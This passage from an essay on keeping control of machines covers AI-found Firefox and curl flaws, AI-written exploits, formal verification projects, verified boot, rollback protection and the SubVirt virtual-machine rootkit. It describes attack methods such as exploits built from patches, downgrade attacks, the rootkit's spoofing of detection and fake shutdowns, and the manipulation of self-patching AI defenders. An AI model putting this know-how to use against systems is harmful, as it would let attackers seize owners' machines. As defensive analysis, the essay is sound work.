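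The jump from 22 to 271 also exaggerates the difference between the two models. Mozilla had improved its own scanning system between the scans and had found many more flaws with the older model after the first 22. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a news item on a site for Linux developers, objected that Mozilla had never run both models on the same code under the same conditions. This matters for ranking the models but much less for the first premise, since the flaws were real whichever model found them.

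If Firefox's flaws were running out, releases should have fixed fewer of them by the autumn. A Firefox release at the end of September fixed 76 flaws (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167. Mozilla rated 108 of these high and none critical (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026).

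| Period or release | Security fixes in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Release at the end of September 2026 | 76 |
| Release of 27 October 2026 | 167 |

The autumn figures are hard to compare with April's. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds internally, instead of grouping them. Three notices covered 316 flaws in Firefox 150. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, so each version covers a shorter period.

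Neither change affects the comparison with 2025, because Mozilla's monthly figures count individual flaws. The October release alone fixed more than five times as many flaws as Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025. Discoveries may have fallen since April, but after eight months of searching with AI they have not returned to their old level.

Others also keep finding flaws that Mozilla missed. In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The number of flaws the model found that Mozilla had already repaired would be even more informative. If it was in the thousands, Firefox may be nearly free of flaws, but if it was about 80, roughly half of the flaws such a model can find were still in Firefox.

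### curl and OpenBSD in 2026

The best evidence that flaws can become scarce comes from curl, a data-transfer program with about 176,000 lines of code, a tiny fraction of a browser's. More than twenty billion copies run on phones, cars, televisions and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a scan by Mythos Preview that reported five flaws as confirmed. The curl team rejected three as false alarms and classed the fourth as an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real flaw of low severity.

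Developers had already scanned curl with several other AI tools over the previous eight to ten months. Those scans led to two to three hundred bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more for published flaws. Stenberg wrote that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, as one would expect if developers had already fixed the easy ones. But researchers reported more suspected problems while he was drafting the post, and he expected further discoveries as the tools and their users improved.

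A flaw can survive for decades even in code as carefully checked as OpenBSD's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found one there that was 27 years old, so it was present for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. The flaw is in the code that tracks which data has arrived over the network. This code compares two position numbers, and the comparison goes wrong if they are about two billion apart, so a number can pass two tests that should be mutually exclusive. The system then tries to use a record that does not exist, which would normally crash the machine rather than give an attacker control.

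Much cheaper models can detect the same mistake if somebody shows them where to look. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the relevant OpenBSD code. One identified the whole problem, another identified most of it, and one classified the code as sound. All eight detected a simpler flaw in another system, FreeBSD. Fort's company sells a competing product, and a reader on LWN pointed out that picking out the right code from a whole operating system is a large part of the work.

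Fort also tested six of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one correctly judged it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. If a tool reports flaws in sound code, a defender cannot use it to tell when no flaws remain.

### Mozilla's case for the defenders

Mozilla argues that attackers have had the advantage because people could find flaws that machines could not. An attacker could spend months of expensive human effort finding one flaw, while a defender would have had to spend that effort on every part of the program. If machines can find every flaw that people can, defenders can search the whole program cheaply, and the attacker's months of work no longer give an advantage. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

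The argument assumes that there is no further class of flaws that only stronger models can find. Mozilla's evidence is that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the AI had found. Mozilla attributes this to Firefox's design, which people divided into separate parts so that they could reason about each one. But Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve. Geer raised a similar worry about machine-written code in 2014.

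The history of fuzzing gives reason to doubt that all of a program's flaws can be found and fixed. Fuzzing made it easy to find flaws that had once taken skilled work, and Mozilla still finds it useful. But it reaches some parts of a program much better than others, and in 2026 AI models found hundreds of flaws in a browser that people had fuzzed for years. A fall in discoveries may therefore show only that the current tool has found the flaws it is good at finding. One reader of *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) similarly objected that "everytime we look harder we find more bugs". The reader thought developers should write programs together with proofs that they are correct, instead of writing faulty programs and then hunting for the mistakes.

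AI can reason about code that random inputs seldom reach, which gives it an advantage over fuzzing. Mozilla claims that the flaws are of familiar kinds, but that doesn't show how many are left. An elite researcher could perhaps also have found each of the 81 flaws that OpenAI found, but Mozilla had not found them.

Developers can also remove a whole class of flaws without finding each one. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering the templates from which the browser builds its internal objects, so Mozilla made those templates unchangeable by default. Mozilla later saw in its records that the AI had tried this kind of escape many times and failed. Such a change can protect against undiscovered flaws, including ones that programmers might introduce later.

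### New flaws in new code

Programmers keep adding flaws to a program as they change it, but it can still have very few at any one time. The average number present equals the number added each year multiplied by the average number of years each one survives. *The Scrutiny Gradient* (Bommarito, 2026), a study of 22 basic Linux projects, found that bugs had lasted a median of 4.7 years before developers fixed them. If programmers add ten flaws a year and each lasts five years, the program has about 50 flaws at any time. If AI tools cut the average life of a flaw to one month, the program would have fewer than one on average, and if flaws arrive at random, it would have none about 43 percent of the time.

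That would be a huge improvement, but it would not satisfy the first premise, because a very capable attacker could watch the program and attack when a new flaw appeared.

The Firefox and curl projects are trying to catch flaws before they release code. In May, Mozilla was planning to have AI check each change as programmers submitted it. curl's developers already use AI reviewers this way, although Stenberg says the reviewers still miss some bugs. In the 2026 essay on instant software, Schneier calls flawless code an impossible goal but thinks that very good tools could make new code "essentially vulnerability-free". At the time, he thought AI was bad at writing secure code, partly because it was trained on so much insecure code.

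### Fixes that nobody has installed

A fix in the source code protects users only once it is installed on their machines. Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the new tools favour defenders, provided defenders can get the patches to users quickly.

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla therefore keeps its reports on repaired flaws private until most users have updated, but anyone can read the changes to Firefox's code. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla had seen signs that the Chinese AI model GLM 5.3 could use a Firefox patch to work out how to attack older versions.

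Exploits used to take long enough to write that defenders had some time to respond. In Ablon and Bogart's data from 2002 to 2016, the median time from finding a flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days, and one in ten exploits took more than 90. By 2024, as Murphy and Stone showed, an AI model could help produce exploits for some published flaws within hours. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and wrote 948 working exploits that let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater access. An owner who waits two weeks to install a patch can no longer assume that attackers will take longer than two weeks to write an exploit.

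Faster discovery of flaws makes the same delay in installing patches more dangerous. The number of published flaws still unpatched on a machine is roughly the number of fixes per month multiplied by the owner's delay in months. With a two-week delay, that is about 12 flaws at any time if there are 25 fixes a month, and about 80 if there are 167. These flaws were already in the program, but attackers can now learn about them from the patches. To keep the number at 12 with 167 fixes a month, the owner would have to install each patch within about two days.

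Owners also do not always know which updates matter for security. Many rely on CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalogue of known flaws. Bommarito searched more than 1.1 million changes to the 22 Linux projects and identified about 23,000 as relevant to security, of which only 5.6 percent had a CVE number. An owner who installs only the updates that the catalogue marks as urgent would miss most of the repairs, while an attacker could still find those repairs by reading the code changes.

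Some devices never get fixes for their flaws. Ablon and Bogart call flaws "immortal" when the product's maker no longer issues updates. Schneier expects internet-connected appliances and industrial equipment to be especially vulnerable, because much of their software is old or poorly written and has no security team to maintain it. Some of it cannot be patched. Better tools for finding flaws make such a device less safe, because attackers can exploit the flaws that the owner has no way to patch.

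### Networks that repair themselves

Schneier's most optimistic scenario removes the delay. AI agents would continuously scan all the software on a network, write a patch whenever they found a flaw, test it on a copy of the system and install it. Defenders would share what their agents found, so each discovery would protect everyone who used the same program. Schneier is less confident that AI can repair flaws than that it can find them, because a patch must not break anything else. Software licences would also have to change, since makers now decide when their products get security patches.

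If a flaw in old software can't be repaired, AI could examine incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach the software. Schneier considers this less valuable than a patch. The flaw remains, and the filter has to recognise every attack that could exploit it.

In this scenario attackers would put more effort into the subtle flaws that remained. They would also trick users, steal passwords and try to manipulate the defending AI systems. Manipulating those systems is a particular threat to an owner's control of a machine, because a system that can install repairs without asking can also install an attacker's software. An owner who relies on such a system to fix flaws must therefore make sure that nobody else can use it.

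## What a proof about software rules out

Defenders cannot be sure that a program has no flaws, however long they search, but a proof can rule out any violation of one exact property. Its value to the defender depends on which property it covers and how well the mathematics matches the real machine.

### Proving that a copy routine stays in its buffer

Suppose the router's settings page lets the household name its wireless network. The page keeps the name in a *buffer*, a stretch of memory reserved for it. This buffer has room for 32 characters, in memory cells 1000 to 1031. The cells from 1032 onwards hold something else, such as the location of the code that the router will run next. A short routine copies whatever a visitor typed into the buffer:

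1. Set *i* to 0.
2. If *i* equals the length of the name, or *i* equals 32, stop.
3. Copy character number *i* of the name (counting from 0) into cell 1000 + *i*.
4. Add 1 to *i* and go back to step 2.

If the programmer had left out "or *i* equals 32", a visitor who typed 40 characters would overwrite cells 1032 to 1039 and might be able to choose what the router runs next. This is a *buffer overflow*, a classic way to take over a computer.

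To verify the routine, somebody first writes a specification. In this case, the routine must write only to cells 1000 to 1031 and eventually stop, for every name, however long. They also need a model of the machine, which is a mathematical description of how the processor and memory behave. In this model, memory is a row of numbered cells, writing to one cell changes no other cell, and the processor carries out the steps in order. The proof must then show that the routine always meets the specification when it runs on the modelled machine.

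The proof depends on *i* being between 0 and 32 whenever the routine reaches step 2. This is true on the first visit, because *i* is 0. Suppose it is true on some visit. If the routine continues to step 3, *i* is not 32, so it is between 0 and 31 and the character goes into a cell between 1000 and 1031. Step 4 then raises *i* to at most 32, so the condition is true on the next visit. It is therefore true on every visit, and the routine never writes outside the buffer. The routine also stops after at most 32 copies, because *i* rises by one each time.

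This reasoning holds for any name the visitor types. If each character can take 256 values, there are about 10⁷⁷ names of exactly 32 characters, so a tester could try only a negligible fraction of them. An attacker may think of a name that no tester tried, but the proof covers it. An attempt to prove the faulty routine correct would fail at step 3, where nothing keeps *i* below 32, which would show the programmer where the mistake is.

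Finally, a *proof checker* such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) points out that this makes AI well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects any step the AI has made up. People still have to read the specification, though not the proof.

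The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including parts the proof does not cover. For the copy routine, it includes the specification, the model, the checker and the physical router. It also includes the compiler, unless the proof is about the compiled machine code.

The model is easy to get wrong. For example, the flaw in Firefox's table code would not exist in a model where numbers can grow without limit, so the checker would accept a proof that holds for the model but not for the real machine.

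### Attacks that nobody listed

Attackers have many ways besides a buffer overflow to make a machine run their code, and they keep inventing more. In one of them, the attacker adds no code but runs fragments of the program's own code in an order its author never intended. A defender who had to write a specification against each technique would always be behind.

*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that the defender doesn't need to list attack techniques. Suppose an internet service adds positive numbers, and somebody has proved only that its output is always positive. A stranger who could run arbitrary code on the service could make it output zero. The proof shows that no input can make it do that, so no input lets a stranger run arbitrary code, even though the specification doesn't mention code injection.

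The same reasoning works for any property that arbitrary code could violate, so even a modest proof rules out the most dangerous class of attack. It does not rule out attacks that give a stranger less freedom. The service would still satisfy the specification if a flaw let a stranger choose which positive number it returned, or if its response time leaked a password. The essay acknowledges that people have overlooked timing leaks.

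The router's specification must therefore also state who may change the software. Otherwise, a stranger who gets past the password check could use the router's legitimate update button to replace it.

### seL4

The usual benchmark for verified software is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that has full power over the machine and keeps other programs apart. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C code and the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took 20 person-years, which the developers estimated they could reduce to eight, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

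The main theorem is that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows, whatever requests other programs make. So no program can crash the kernel or take it over with a carefully crafted request. Later proofs showed that the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission, and that the machine code matches the C on certain processors.

These guarantees depend on assumptions. The original proof assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and several hundred lines of assembly language (instructions written directly for the processor). The later machine-code proof removed the need to assume the compiler was correct. The theorem also covered only a kernel running on a single processor core. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the multi-core version remained unverified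 because researchers lacked good ways to reason about programs running at the same time.

The same essay used seL4 to estimate how much work larger proofs would take. The few available studies suggest that the effort grows with the square of the program's size. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, roughly 4,000 times as many as seL4, so verifying it would take 16 million times the work. Even starting from eight person-years for seL4, verifying Linux would take 128 million person-years. A 2008 estimate put the work of writing Linux at 7,500 person-years.

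If the effort needed for a proof grows with the square of the program's size, a hundredfold speed-up lets the same team verify a program only ten times as large in the same time. The essay put the limit at around a million lines with a hundredfold speed-up from AI, but described a threefold to tenfold speed-up as more plausible over the next few years.

By the essay's formula, verifying a single million-line program would take 200,000 person-years, but verifying a hundred separate programs of 10,000 lines each would take only 2,000. The second figure is lower because it leaves out any proof that the hundred programs work correctly together. The largest verification project of 2026 also verified programs separately, without such a proof.

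### The large proofs of 2026

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for example to read images or compressed files. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company.

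The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each already had a *harness*, a short program that passes an input to the library. The method in *Pre-QED* (2026) first compiled the library and harness into one program, with extra checks that make the program crash whenever it uses memory incorrectly. Claude then wrote a proof about how this program behaves on every input up to a certain size.

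EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a harness passes data to a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The modelled machine runs Linux on a RISC-V processor, a comparatively simple design.

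*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. According to *Pre-QED*, some of the bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

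Arbitrary code could make a program crash, so by the same reasoning as for the adding service, each of these proofs also rules out code injection through the entry point it covers. But most people run the libraries on other processors, with a different version of the standard C library, the basic code that nearly every C program uses. Their copies contain different machine code, so the proofs do not cover them.

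The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are working on formal verification for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about one complete x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic and V12 started the project in mid-September and published this proof on 30 October.

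The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. It shows that every run that reaches the program's main part ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck while glibc is still preparing the program, but the theorem limits what the run can do before it fails, such as what it can print.

Real x86 programs are much harder to reason about than the RISC-V ones. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor Zellic chose. An equivalent RISC-V routine, from the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and four jumps.

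Zellic's theorem covers only programs that do one thing at a time and have their libraries built in. It also assumes that the program runs on the same processor model as the developers' test machine, that Linux always grants the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

In November, Google DeepMind published *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), which proves much more demanding properties for parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proofs show that outsiders cannot learn the secret that two people agree on when they start a conversation, and that each person can be sure who the other is. They also show that a thief who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

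The modelled machine has an AArch64 processor, the kind in nearly all modern phones. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then wrote the proofs without help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it proved the approved specification. The proofs total about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

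Those 26,000 trusted lines are about three times the length of seL4. A mistake in them could make the theorem meaningless, even if Lean checks the other 6.5 million lines correctly. The guarantees also cover only the messages and their keys, so someone who takes over the phone through another program can still read the conversation on its screen.

The project closest to a whole verified machine verifies xv6, a small teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof for its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of code. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. The proof covers the code that starts the machine, the locks that keep processor cores from interfering with each other, and file recovery after a crash.

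The theorem is that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. It does not yet establish that every program keeps making progress or that one program cannot read another's data. A machine that satisfied the theorem could still freeze or leak a password.

| Software | Main property proved | Lines of proof | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The C code follows its specification | 200,000 | Single-core; trusts the hardware and start-up code |
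| 123 open-source libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | RISC-V; only the uses in the harnesses |
| Signal's library | Secrecy and authentication of messages | 6.5 million | 26,000 trusted lines; not the rest of the phone |
| xv6 kernel | No crash; a few programs run correctly | 1.6 million | Does not exclude freezing or leaks |

### How verified software can still fail

A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people wanted. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that each item in the result be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

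A correct specification may also cover too little. *Pre-QED* shows that a proof based on a harness covers only the way the harness uses the library, so the proof can be valid even if the library has bugs. For example, a harness for an image library might open a picture, read it and close it. If another program closes the same picture twice, the library might corrupt its memory, and the proof would still be valid. A router maker that relies on such a proof must make sure the router uses the library the way the harness does.

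A proof can also be about a description of a program instead of the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean, and from a couple of short prompts got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real and that this is an excellent way to find them. But they argue that it does not show the code is correct, because a proof about a description applies to the real program only if the two match.

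Other failures occur where verified code meets unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols the developers had proved correct. Most came from false assumptions about the surrounding software, such as how the operating system handles files and network messages.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent case. Fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used method of compressing data, revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that runs alongside every Lean program. The proof covered the compression code but not the runtime. That doesn't help the machine's owner, because an attacker can use an overflow in either.

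Customers may not know which parts of a product have a proof. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities that the firm had reported in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which sells verified software. Cryspen published a reply on the strengths and limits of formal verification. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. The system's developers had announced a project to verify all of its core components, but the completed proofs established strong properties only for certain parts.

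The compiler is also part of the trusted computing base, but it can be verified too. CompCert, a verified compiler for most of the C language, took about six person-years to develop. For *CompCert4Lean* (2026), AI coding agents moved CompCert's proofs from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, though they had the original proofs to work from. CompCert's theorem is that if the original program cannot go wrong, the compiled program does only what the original allows. But this guarantee depends on unverified code that runs before and after the main compiler, including the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program.

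Proofs about machine code avoid this problem by starting from the finished program. If the compiler, the runtime or a built-in library introduced a flaw, that flaw is in the machine code, and the proof fails. The parts still outside the proof are mainly the operating system and the processor.

### Hardware that differs from its model

The best-known example of hardware departing from its model is Spectre, a group of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor starts executing the instructions that will probably come next before it has determined whether the program will reach them. If the program takes a different path, the processor discards the results.

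Suppose a program checks that a user has requested one of the first 32 cells in a list before it reads the cell. An attacker can train the processor to predict that the check will succeed, then request a cell far outside the list. The processor reads the forbidden cell before the check finishes and uses its value to choose another location to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the contents of the second location remain in its *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker can infer the secret value by measuring which location now loads quickly.

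The hardware model in seL4's proofs did not include this guessing or the timing of the cache, so the theorems remained valid but did not rule out the leak on real processors.

Spectre threatens control of a machine less than it threatens privacy, because it lets an attacker read memory but not change it. The attacker gains control only if a stolen secret is enough to take over the machine, as an administrator's password might be. The provider's router needs only a public key to check that an update is genuine, so the secret key that signs updates can stay at the provider, where no leak from the router could reveal it.

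Rowhammer, the attack that Darmani's assumption of secure software left out, is more dangerous in this respect because it changes memory. The proof about the copy routine relies on the assumption that writing to one cell changes no other cell, which is false on memory vulnerable to Rowhammer.

A model can also contain ordinary mistakes. While verifying xv6, the researchers found 11 bugs in the kernel, one in the RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean. A mistake in a shared model can undermine every proof that relies on it, but each new project that uses the model is another chance to find the mistake.

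### Keles's objection

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (November 2026), the programmer Alperen Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified", because it is only accurate to say that somebody has verified certain properties of a program. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, but finds a bug report more convincing than a proof because anyone can run the reported input and watch the program fail. To judge a proof, a person has to understand the specification, the model of the machine and the checker, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the proof's claim about every possible input.

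Keles adds that the field used to rely on reputation. When researchers announced seL4 or CompCert, others assumed the theorems were worth proving, because the work took years and careers depended on it. Experts also reviewed these systems closely and built on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than the same experts could review.

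Keles says that proofs about machine code solve a small part of the problem. They remove the compiler from the trusted computing base, and one model of the processor can serve programs written in any language. The models of the processor and of Linux still have to be trusted, and both are large. Leip is more hopeful about these models, because a shared model has to be checked only once, however many programs people later verify with it. This seems right, but it doesn't help with the specifications, since each program needs its own.

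Keles also objects that some software has no exact definition of correctness. Engineers can specify what a database should do, but nobody can write a formula for a good user interface. This is a serious obstacle to proving that a whole product works as people want, but less of one to keeping control of a machine. The provider only needs to prove that nothing a stranger types into the router's settings page can change the router's software, and that proof does not require a definition of a good settings page.

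### How far away a whole verified machine is

No one has joined these results into a proof about a complete, widely used computer. The library proofs assume that Linux behaves as their model describes, and nobody has proved that it does. The xv6 project proved this kind of result for its own kernel, but Linux has about 6,000 times as much code. A complete proof for the router would also have to cover the program that checks its software at start-up and every chip that can write directly to its memory.

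The provider could make the task much smaller by choosing different software. If a verified kernel keeps the settings page separate from the program that installs updates, a stranger who takes over the page gains access to whatever it handles, but not control of the router. The page could then contain flaws without violating the first premise. The provider would still need proofs about the kernel, the update program and the start-up code, and a guarantee that no chip can bypass the kernel. The code to verify might total tens of thousands of lines instead of millions. Verification on that scale took many person-years in 2009, but AI agents now do much of the work.

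The provider would also have to keep the proofs up to date. A proof applies to one version of a program, and any change to the code may invalidate it. AI can help repair the proof, but someone must still decide whether the specification should change too. This work is easier for a router that does the same few jobs for years than for a browser that gains new features every month.

Even a finished proof is of little use if nobody installs the software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, yet it has far fewer users than OpenSSL, which is unverified. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, developers would have to rewrite their applications to use miTLS. A provider that chooses all the software on its routers could make such a change without waiting for anyone else.

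## How installed software decides what can be installed next

Verified software protects a router only while it is running. Each time the router starts up, other code has to load the verified software from the storage chip. A rival who can change that code or the chip's contents can take control of the router without finding a flaw in the verified software. The argument's second premise, that software already on a machine can determine what anyone installs next, therefore depends on how the machine starts up, how it accepts updates and who holds the keys.

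### Checking each stage at start-up

A device's *firmware* is the software stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. A rival who rewrites the firmware still controls the device after a restart. To prevent this, a device can check its firmware every time it starts, beginning from a *root of trust*, a key or piece of code that the maker usually fixes in hardware.

*Verified Boot*, from the Android Open Source Project, describes, for example, how each stage of an Android phone's startup checks the next before handing over to it. A hardware-protected root of trust checks the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system. The boot loader then checks the kernel and the other parts of the system. A rival who replaces one stage therefore has to get past the check by the stage before it.

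The checks use digital signatures. The phone's maker signs each version of Android with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, only the maker knows the private key, and the phone holds the public key, typically in read-only storage.

The maker signs a *hash*, a short number calculated from the data that would almost certainly change if the data did. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains that the phone loads the whole of a small part, such as the kernel, calculates its hash and compares it with the expected one. The main system is too large for this, so the phone uses a tree of hashes. The lowest level has a hash for each block of data, each higher hash covers several below it, and the maker's signature covers the one at the top. The phone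 can then check each block as it reads it. If each hash covers two others, a million blocks need only about 20 levels.

If the kernel fails its check, the phone does not start. If a block of the main system fails its check later, the phone restarts and then treats the damaged data as unreadable until someone installs a new system. An attacker who can write to the phone's storage can therefore disable the phone, but cannot take control of it this way.

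With this design, the maker decides what runs on the phone, even though someone else bought it. Some phones, including Google's Pixel, also let the owner add a key. The owner has to confirm this physically, so malware cannot add one alone, and the phone then shows a notice at every start that it is loading a custom system. An owner may also be able to unlock the phone so that it will start any system. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* rules require physical confirmation for this too. Unlocking erases the user's data, so a thief cannot read it by unlocking a stolen phone.

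A valid signature shows who approved the software, but the software can still have flaws. An attacker can wait until a phone has started, exploit a flaw in the running system and control it until the next restart. The restart removes the attacker by loading the maker's version again, but that version still has the flaw.

### Updates and old versions

A device can check updates in the same way. As long as the maker's private key stays secret and nobody can forge signatures, only the maker can produce an update that the device will accept. But if a rival can replace the public key on the device, the device will then accept updates signed by the rival. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* therefore counts the keys used to check updates as part of the firmware that a server must protect. Criminals can use signatures too, as Conficker's creators did for the worm's updates.

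Old versions are also a risk because their signatures are still valid. Suppose version 7 of a phone's system has a serious flaw and version 8 repairs it. An attacker who briefly controls version 8 through another flaw could install version 7, restart the phone and use the old flaw to install something that survives restarts. According to the Android documentation, the attacker then "permanently owns the device" and can disable updates.

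The remedy is *rollback protection*. The phone records the latest version number in storage where it can detect tampering, and refuses to start anything older. Once the record is at 8, the phone won't start version 7, even though the maker signed it. This also restricts the owner, who can't go back to version 7 if version 8 is faulty and has to wait for version 9.

Devices also need a way to recover from damaged firmware. In 2018 the US standards agency NIST published guidelines on protecting firmware, detecting unauthorised changes and recovering from attacks. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes how some data-centre machines keep a "golden" image, a trusted copy of the firmware that they can return to. The golden image needs updating too, because if it has a known flaw, an attacker could damage the current firmware to make the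 machine return to it.

### Why the lower layer wins

The start-up checks work because each stage runs before the software it checks and can prevent that software from running. *SubVirt* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2006) studied what happens when an attacker's software runs underneath the owner's.

Software runs in layers, with applications on top of the operating system and the operating system on top of the hardware. Each layer gets all its information about the machine from the layer below. An application can't read memory directly, for example, because the operating system controls which part of it the application can access. King and colleagues argue that whichever side occupies the lower layer therefore controls the system.

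They describe how attackers and defenders had been moving to lower layers of the system for years. Early attackers replaced ordinary programs, such as the one that lists what is running, with versions that left out the malware. Defenders could easily detect this with other ordinary programs, so attackers moved into the operating system's kernel, and defenders followed. When both are in the kernel, neither has a built-in advantage, and whichever better anticipates the other's moves wins.

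SubVirt moved the attacker one layer further down, beneath the operating system. It used a *virtual-machine monitor*, a program that simulates a whole computer on which an operating system can run. King and colleagues installed one underneath existing copies of Windows and Linux. After the next restart, the owner's operating system ran inside the simulated computer, with almost no visible difference. The malware ran outside it, where it could record keystrokes and search for passwords. The owner's security software could reach only the simulated disk, so it could not delete the malware.

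Software running inside a simulated computer could not rely on its own checks. One existing detection program used a processor instruction that gives a different result in a simulated computer, but King and colleagues added 104 lines of code that recognised the program and supplied the result a normal computer would give.

The hidden layer lost control only from when the power came on until its own code started. To avoid that gap, it faked restarts by restarting only the simulated computer. It could also fake a shutdown by putting the real machine to sleep, so that the fans stopped and the screen went dark. On some machines, the power light was the only sign that the machine was not off. King and colleagues therefore recommend unplugging a suspect machine before starting it from a clean disc.

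Getting into the lower layer required administrator rights and a change to the start-up sequence. A defender who is already in that layer can prevent that change. King and colleagues built such a defence, with a separate virtual machine that checked the signature on every attempted change to the start-up code.

The second premise is therefore true only for software that arrives through the layers an incumbent controls. A verified kernel can control which programs run on it, but not what the boot loader does before the kernel starts. It also may not control the machine's other chips. Network cards, disk controllers and USB controllers have their own processors, and researchers have found malware in their firmware.

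### The resurrecting duckling

The layers determine who can enforce a rule about installing software. In *The Resurrecting Duckling*, Stajano and Anderson (1999) proposed a rule for deciding whom a device should obey. They wanted a new television or burglar alarm to obey its buyer and ignore the neighbour's remote control, but also to accept a new owner if the buyer sold it.

The name comes from the way a newly hatched duckling treats the first moving thing that makes a sound as its mother. A new device is *imprintable*, meaning it will accept a secret key from anyone. The first party to send one becomes its owner, and the device is then *imprinted* and accepts commands only from that party. It stays imprinted until it "dies", which erases the key and makes it imprintable again. The hardware can repeat this cycle any number of times, with a different owner each time.

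This gives first-installer control an exact meaning. It begins when a party is the first to give its key to an imprintable machine and ends at the next reset, so how long it lasts depends on who can cause a reset.

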